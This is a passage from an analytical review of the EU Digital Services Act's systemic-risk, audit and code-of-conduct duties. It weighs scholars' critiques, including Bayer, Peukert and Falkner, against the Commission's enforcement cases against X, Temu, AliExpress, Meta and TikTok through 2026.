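Bayer therefore distinguishes liability, which follows a breach of the law, from responsibility, a duty to take care beforehand. The drawback is that this duty is vague. She finds that the measures listed in Article 35, though they look detailed, mostly name areas where the legislator expects adjustments, and repeat duties from elsewhere in the Act. She doubts that risk management will be enough to deal with the platforms' influence on public debate.

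### Who decides what counts as a risk

The German legal scholar Alexander Peukert, whose criticism Bayer reports, objects to the phrase "any negative effects" on fundamental rights. Rights often conflict. A newspaper that exposes a minister's affair has a negative effect on the minister's private life, but the exposure can still be justified. If almost everything is a risk, a company has to choose which risks to act on, and the Commission has to choose which of those decisions to penalise, although no parliament has voted on the priorities. A company facing a possible fine also has a reason to guess what the Commission would like and do a little more than that.

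The best reply is that appeals and lawsuits cannot address how a platform's systems work overall. A user can challenge the removal of her post, but not a ranking system's general tendency to favour angry posts. Niklas Eder's article *Making systemic risk assessments work* starts from this gap. It acknowledges that the Act defines the risks and remedies vaguely, but sees a "virtuous loop" in the Act's procedures. Companies publish their findings, outsiders criticise them, and the next round can improve on the last. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* similarly describes self-assessment as a way for platforms, regulators and the public to build shared knowledge. On this view, fixing the definitions in 2022 would have committed the EU to guesses about systems that few people outside the companies understood.

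This reply depends on the reports improving. *From first to second iteration* (2026), by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compares seven services' published reports on elections and civic discourse. They found no substantive progress between the first round and the second. Platforms still mainly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign influence campaigns, and rarely examined whether their own ranking or payment schemes caused harm. LinkedIn was a partial exception. Facebook and Instagram submitted nearly identical reports, although politics works differently on the two services.

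The platforms also listed many countermeasures without figures showing whether any of them worked. Liberties and EPD are campaign groups and scored the reports on their own scale, but anyone can check that the figures are missing. Their finding about bad actors is more telling, because several companies are still describing the risk of manipulation that the 2020 draft covered, while the adopted Act covers risks from the service itself.

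### The Board's annual reports

The Board's yearly report on systemic risks, first published in November 2025, must also identify best practices for reducing them. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, read the first report partly as a political document. The Board repeatedly stressed free expression and warned that companies may remove too much, while the American government was calling the DSA censorship. Scott also noted how much regulators still depended on companies to point out problems.

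Watolla criticises the Board for summarising the platforms' reports instead of examining them. The Board did not show which sources supported which claims, compare how common the risks were across services or countries, or identify any best practices. These criticisms are fair because the Act asks for an assessment.

Another of her objections, that the Board covered only harms that had already happened, rests on a misreading. She quotes the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which means that it left those harms out. That omission is the real problem, because readers cannot check the platforms' predictions against what happened.

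The second report, which the Board adopted on 1 July 2026, draws on the assessments of 25 services. It sorts countermeasures by type of service and warns that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap rather than because it works. The Board again declined to call anything a best practice, on the ground that the Act is still at an early stage, so companies cannot learn from either report what the regulators consider sufficient.

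Reports that concentrate on bad actors can miss the risks of generative AI. Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that works on elections, told the European Board for Digital Services that several chatbots had given wrong or invented answers to ordinary questions about candidates, voting procedures and eligibility, although nobody was trying to manipulate the chatbots. Article 34 can cover such a chatbot when it is part of a very large platform or search engine, and the duty to assess important new features before launch suits chatbots added this way. The article covers a standalone chatbot only if it qualifies as a very large service itself.

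### The advertising business model

The editors argue that advertising that depends on attention is the root of the problem. If they are right, the DSA looks like a strange remedy, because it still lets platforms earn their money from advertising and rank posts by how long they hold people's attention. The Act does forbid platforms to use sensitive data to target advertisements, or to target advertisements at children by profiling them. Very large platforms must also keep a public archive of their advertisements and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Bayer wrote in 2024 that the Act treats recommender systems "rather gently", although they are central to how platforms govern content.

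The editors recognized this difficulty in 2021. They wrote that platforms earn substantial income from disinformation and extreme content, and would give it up only in response to clear, enforceable expectations. But they also observed that the draft left the industry largely to decide what the risk duties required. By their reasoning, the draft was unlikely to change the platforms' business model.

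The adopted Act gives regulators more power than this objection suggests. Article 35 covers the design of a service, its recommender system and its advertising, so the Commission could press for changes to how a platform earns money. It would have to connect the business model to a particular risk on a particular service, which is slow. A general ban on this kind of advertising would be quicker, but it would also affect small businesses that rely on it and users who do not want to pay. It would not remove the incentive entirely either, because a platform funded by subscriptions also benefits when people keep coming back.

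The connection is easiest to make for compulsive use. In its second report, the Board notes that ranking for engagement may lead to "addiction-like behaviour" even when none of the content is harmful. Endless scrolling can keep a teenager awake whatever she is watching, and a regulator can ask a platform to turn it off without judging whether any post is true.

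## Whether the duties can be checked: transparency, audits and codes

Anyone with an account can see whether a platform has turned off endless scrolling, but it is much harder to tell whether it has done enough to protect an election. Two passages in the 2021 volume discuss how far outsiders could check the duties in the draft DSA. They suggest different answers, although Bayer wrote or co-wrote both.

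### Two judgements on the draft

In her own chapter, Bayer wrote that platforms ranked lawful posts without transparency or accountability, and she did not expect the draft Digital Services Act to change this. Its codes of conduct would set goals after some consultation. Platforms would have to report whether they had met those goals, but "without legal consequences".

That last remark applies only to the goals in the codes. A platform that failed to publish its advertising archive would break the regulation itself and risk a fine.

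The four editors sorted the draft's duties by how easily a regulator could check them. They thought the rules on notices and transparency were strict. For very large platforms, they considered the duties on recommender and advertising transparency, data access and the appointment of compliance officers "straightforward and easily controllable". They expected trouble with the duties to assess risks, reduce them and undergo an independent audit, all of which the draft left the industry to define.

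The two judgements conflict most over recommender systems. The editors thought a regulator could easily check their transparency, while Bayer thought nobody could hold platforms to account for ranking. Both can be right, because a regulator can check whether a platform has published its main ranking criteria without having the power to object to them. A platform that truthfully discloses that it favours whatever keeps people watching has met the transparency duty without changing its ranking.

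### What follows a negative audit

If an auditor concluded that a video platform's protection against election fraud was too weak, the auditor would make recommendations under Article 28 of the draft, and the platform would have a month to say how it would carry them out. The platform could also decline, as long as it gave reasons and described any alternative measures. The editors could not tell whether a national coordinator could reject those reasons, and they found no clear rule on who could declare a platform's measures insufficient.

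The draft was a little stronger than they suggested. Article 50 let the coordinator find that a very large platform had breached any of its special duties, including the duty to reduce risks. But a national authority normally had to act first. The Commission could step in mainly when the coordinator failed to act, asked for help, or found a breach that the platform did not fix.

The adopted Act begins the same way. Article 37 gives the platform a month to respond and the same choice between complying and explaining. Under Article 42 it must send the audit report and its response to the coordinator and the Commission, and publish both within three months. The main changes come after that:

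- Article 56 makes the Commission the only enforcer of the special duties, and Article 66 lets it open a case as soon as it suspects a breach.
- Article 72 lets the Commission appoint its own experts and auditors.
- Articles 73 and 74 let it decide that a platform's measures are inadequate and impose a fine.
- Article 75 then requires the platform to produce an action plan, which must include a further audit. The Commission decides whether the plan is good enough.

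These articles determine who can overrule the platform, but they do not oblige the Commission to act after a negative audit. Bayer concluded in 2024 that an audit can lead to a penalty only indirectly. The consequences of breaking a code are also mild. Under Article 45, if signatories systematically fail to keep their commitments, the Commission and the Board may "invite" them to act.

### Reports and the people who read them

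Bayer notes in her 2024 chapter that legislators considerably strengthened the reporting duties after the first draft. Platforms must report how many notices and complaints they receive, how they decided them and the median time they took to do so. Very large services must report every six months. They must also state how many moderators they have for each official EU language, how those moderators are trained, and how accurate their automated tools are in each language. The platform with few Slovak-speaking moderators now has to publish their number, which could expose the problem.

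Bayer was less sure that the rest of these formal statistics would be informative. She argued that transparency has an effect only if people analyse the information and act on it. Ordinary users are unlikely to search an advertising archive to find out who paid for which adverts, so the Act depends on researchers and campaign groups to do it.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For non-public data, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks their independence and their project before asking the platform for access. The project must concern systemic risks or the measures against them. Bayer foresaw a shortage of independent experts, because many people with the right skills work for platforms, policy bodies or advocacy groups.

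Falkner (2026), in *Favouring Platforms over Citizens*, cites a study of 27 data requests across the EU, which found that meaningful data was still hard to get. The study appeared before the route to non-public data opened in October 2025, so it cannot show how well that route works.

### The traps in auditing

The most detailed criticism in Bayer's chapter concerns the auditors. A very large platform chooses and pays its own auditor, and there were only 19 such platforms when she wrote. An auditor that gives one of them a bad report may become less popular with the others, and it cannot replace the lost business with smaller platforms because they do not need these audits. Bayer thinks it will be hard to prevent platforms from capturing their auditors.

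Article 37 sets time limits to prevent this. An auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the audit in the 12 months before or after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Bayer considers 12 months too short. A firm could build a ranking system for a platform and audit that system a year later. The ten-year limit troubles her because it shrinks an already small market. She also cites research showing that auditors improve as they get to know a client, and that most fraud occurs in the first year of a new engagement.

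Her other objection is that audits reduce a matter of degree to a yes or no, which loses the main advantage of a flexible risk duty. A platform can reduce a risk a little, a lot or hardly at all, but the auditor has to give a positive or negative opinion. The Act also allows "positive with comments", but only if the comments do not substantially affect the outcome.

The Commission had already dealt with part of this problem. Its rules on audits, adopted in October 2023, require a separate conclusion on each duty, so readers can see which duties a platform met. But a single negative conclusion still makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed in one reporting duty could get the same overall result as one that ignored its effect on elections.

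Auditors also have no benchmark for how much effort is enough. Bayer hoped that standards and Commission rules would supply one over the following years. The Board declined to name best practices in its first two reports, so auditors have had to use their own judgement on the hardest questions.

### Why put the details in a code?

The first version of the EU's code of practice on disinformation, from 2018, was vague and had no sanctions. Media regulators found that platforms described their achievements too favourably. The strengthened version of 2022 attaches specific measures and reporting indicators to each commitment, and signatories choose which measures to adopt. The Commission chairs a task force that keeps the code up to date. Its members come from the signatories, media regulators and a network of disinformation researchers.

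Bayer begins her case for codes by explaining why legislators avoided hard rules on ranking. She says nobody can reliably prove that a particular ranking decision caused a particular social harm, and manipulators change their methods faster than legislators can change a law. Another reason is constitutional, because the EU legislates on platforms mainly through its power over the internal market, while protecting public debate is normally a matter for member states. But a giant company can ignore a small state acting alone. Codes let the EU pursue the public interest despite this limit, which critics call "competence creep".

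No company has to sign the code. But a very large platform must reduce its risks anyway, and one that has followed none of the Act's recommendations will find it harder to show that it has met that duty. Bayer goes further and writes that platforms can expect to fulfil the duty by keeping their commitments under the code. This contradicts Recital 104 of the Act, under which taking part in a code does not in itself create a presumption of compliance.

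Bayer is more convincing about the power the disinformation code gives platforms. The code asks them to make authoritative information more prominent and disinformation less so, without requiring them to treat political viewpoints equally. She compares this to eastern martial arts, since the EU uses the platforms' power instead of fighting it. But someone has to decide which sources are authoritative, and she points out that in some countries the government spreads disinformation.

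Legislators left the demotion of lawful falsehoods to a code, which avoided the question of whether a law could require it. If a statute ordered platforms to demote such content, people could challenge it in court as a restriction on free expression. A voluntary commitment can have much the same effect on what people see and is far harder to challenge. This seems a stronger objection to co-regulation than the usual complaint that codes are too weak.

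Under the 2016 code on illegal hate speech, the Commission checked every year how quickly platforms responded to notices and how much they removed. Nobody checked whether the removed posts were illegal, so a platform could improve its score by deleting lawful ones.

In February 2025 the Commission and the Board accepted the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective 1 July. Auditors must now check whether very large signatories keep their commitments, which addresses part of the editors' 2021 complaint. Breaking a commitment is still not an offence in itself, and companies can still leave, as Twitter did in May 2023, or promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments, so auditors have less to check at Google than the 2022 text suggests.

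### Did the platforms get the law they wanted?

Gerda Falkner, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, thinks they largely did. She collected 664 policy demands from 280 articles in two specialist news services, covering 2019 to 2022, and compared the demands on the four most disputed questions with the adopted text. Legislators chose the weakest option under discussion on liability, illegal content and harmful content, and the second weakest on tracking and profiling users.

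Falkner also doubts that voluntary codes work. She cites a Commission study that called for sanctions, and research by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita on the 2024 European election. Maldita found that five large platforms took no visible action on 45% of the posts that fact-checkers had debunked, and YouTube took none on 75%. Platforms may have quietly reduced the reach of some of these posts. Outsiders could not see this, which limits the study but also supports Bayer's complaint about ranking.

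The difficulty with Falkner's argument is that her scale places a duty on platforms to monitor everything for illegal or harmful content at its citizen-friendly end. Citizens would lose privacy and some of their lawful speech under such a duty, and Green members of the European Parliament opposed even a narrower rule to stop deleted material from reappearing. Platforms and defenders of civil liberties sometimes wanted the same thing. Falkner also reports that Mark Zuckerberg had called for EU action on harmful content, while the Commission and several governments preferred to leave such content out.

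Her case is stronger on advertising. Many members of the Parliament wanted to ban advertising based on tracking, but companies lobbied hard against a ban and the Commission never proposed one. Her table slightly understates the result, though, because it treats an option without profiling as something legislators passed over, when Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer one for their recommendations. Her four questions also leave out audits and the Commission's power to fine, both of which she accepts are improvements on what came before.

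### What the Commission has enforced

In her 2024 chapter, Bayer calls the DSA "more a research project than a regulation". In her view, the Act makes companies, regulators, researchers and users produce information that may later lead to better rules. But she expected a continuing power struggle between the Commission and the largest platforms, and worried that Europe's scattered national coordinators would be weaker than a single regulator like Ofcom. When she finished the manuscript, the Commission had not yet fined anyone under the Act.

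The Commission issued the first fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, its advertising archive was unreliable, and it did not give researchers proper access to public data. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

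The editors' list of duties that are easy to check included advertising transparency and data access. The checkmark fell under a ban on deceptive design, which the Parliament had added to the draft. The Commission still took two years from opening the case to reach its decision. Even an obvious breach may take a long time to prove to the standard a court will expect.

Less than six months later, on 28 May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for breaching the risk duties, much sooner than the editors' distinction would suggest. RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reports that Temu had not diligently identified, analysed and assessed the systemic risks from illegal products. On 20 July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods. Stan (2026),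 in *AliExpress fine*, calls this the largest DSA penalty up to then.

Officials could check Temu's assessment because product law sets a standard independent of the company. An official can order a toy, test it in a laboratory and compare the result with what the marketplace wrote about its risks. The Commission's evidence against Temu included test purchases. There is no comparable test for risks to public debate. The editors were therefore right that some duties are much harder to check than others, but the difficulty depends on the kind of risk as well as the kind of duty.

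After Temu was fined, the Commission accepted the company's five-measure action plan in October 2026. Temu must produce a risk analysis specific to its marketplace, use reliable metrics to test whether its measures work, and examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods. It must deliver an interim assessment within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). These demands address the lack of figures that civil society groups have criticised in social media companies' reports.

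An honest assessment alone does not make a marketplace safer, and the European Commission has pursued safety separately. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, from November 2026, concerns the duty to reduce the risk of illegal products. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

Cases against Meta come closer to the editors' original concern with how platforms distribute content. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission found fault with the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission has also accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertising (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services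 Act*). It accepted Meta's promises to improve its procedures for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

| Company | Subject of the case | How the editors rated the duty in 2021 | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Advertising archive and data access | Easy to check | €120 million fine, which also covers the checkmark |
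| Meta | Notices and complaints | Strict rules | Commitments accepted |
| Temu | Assessing the risk of illegal goods | Hard to check | €200 million fine and action plan |
| AliExpress | Illegal and unsafe goods | Hard to check | €550 million fine |
| Temu | Reducing the risk of illegal goods | Hard to check | Preliminary finding |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Hard to check | Preliminary finding |
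| Meta | Addictive design | Hard to check | Finding announced in July 2026 |

None of these cases depends on showing that a platform damaged an election or public debate. The Commission did open a case about election risks against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. To win, the Commission must show that TikTok's precautions were unreasonable for a risk that there is no agreed way to measure. It does not have to prove that TikTok changed the result, because Article 34 also covers foreseeable effects.
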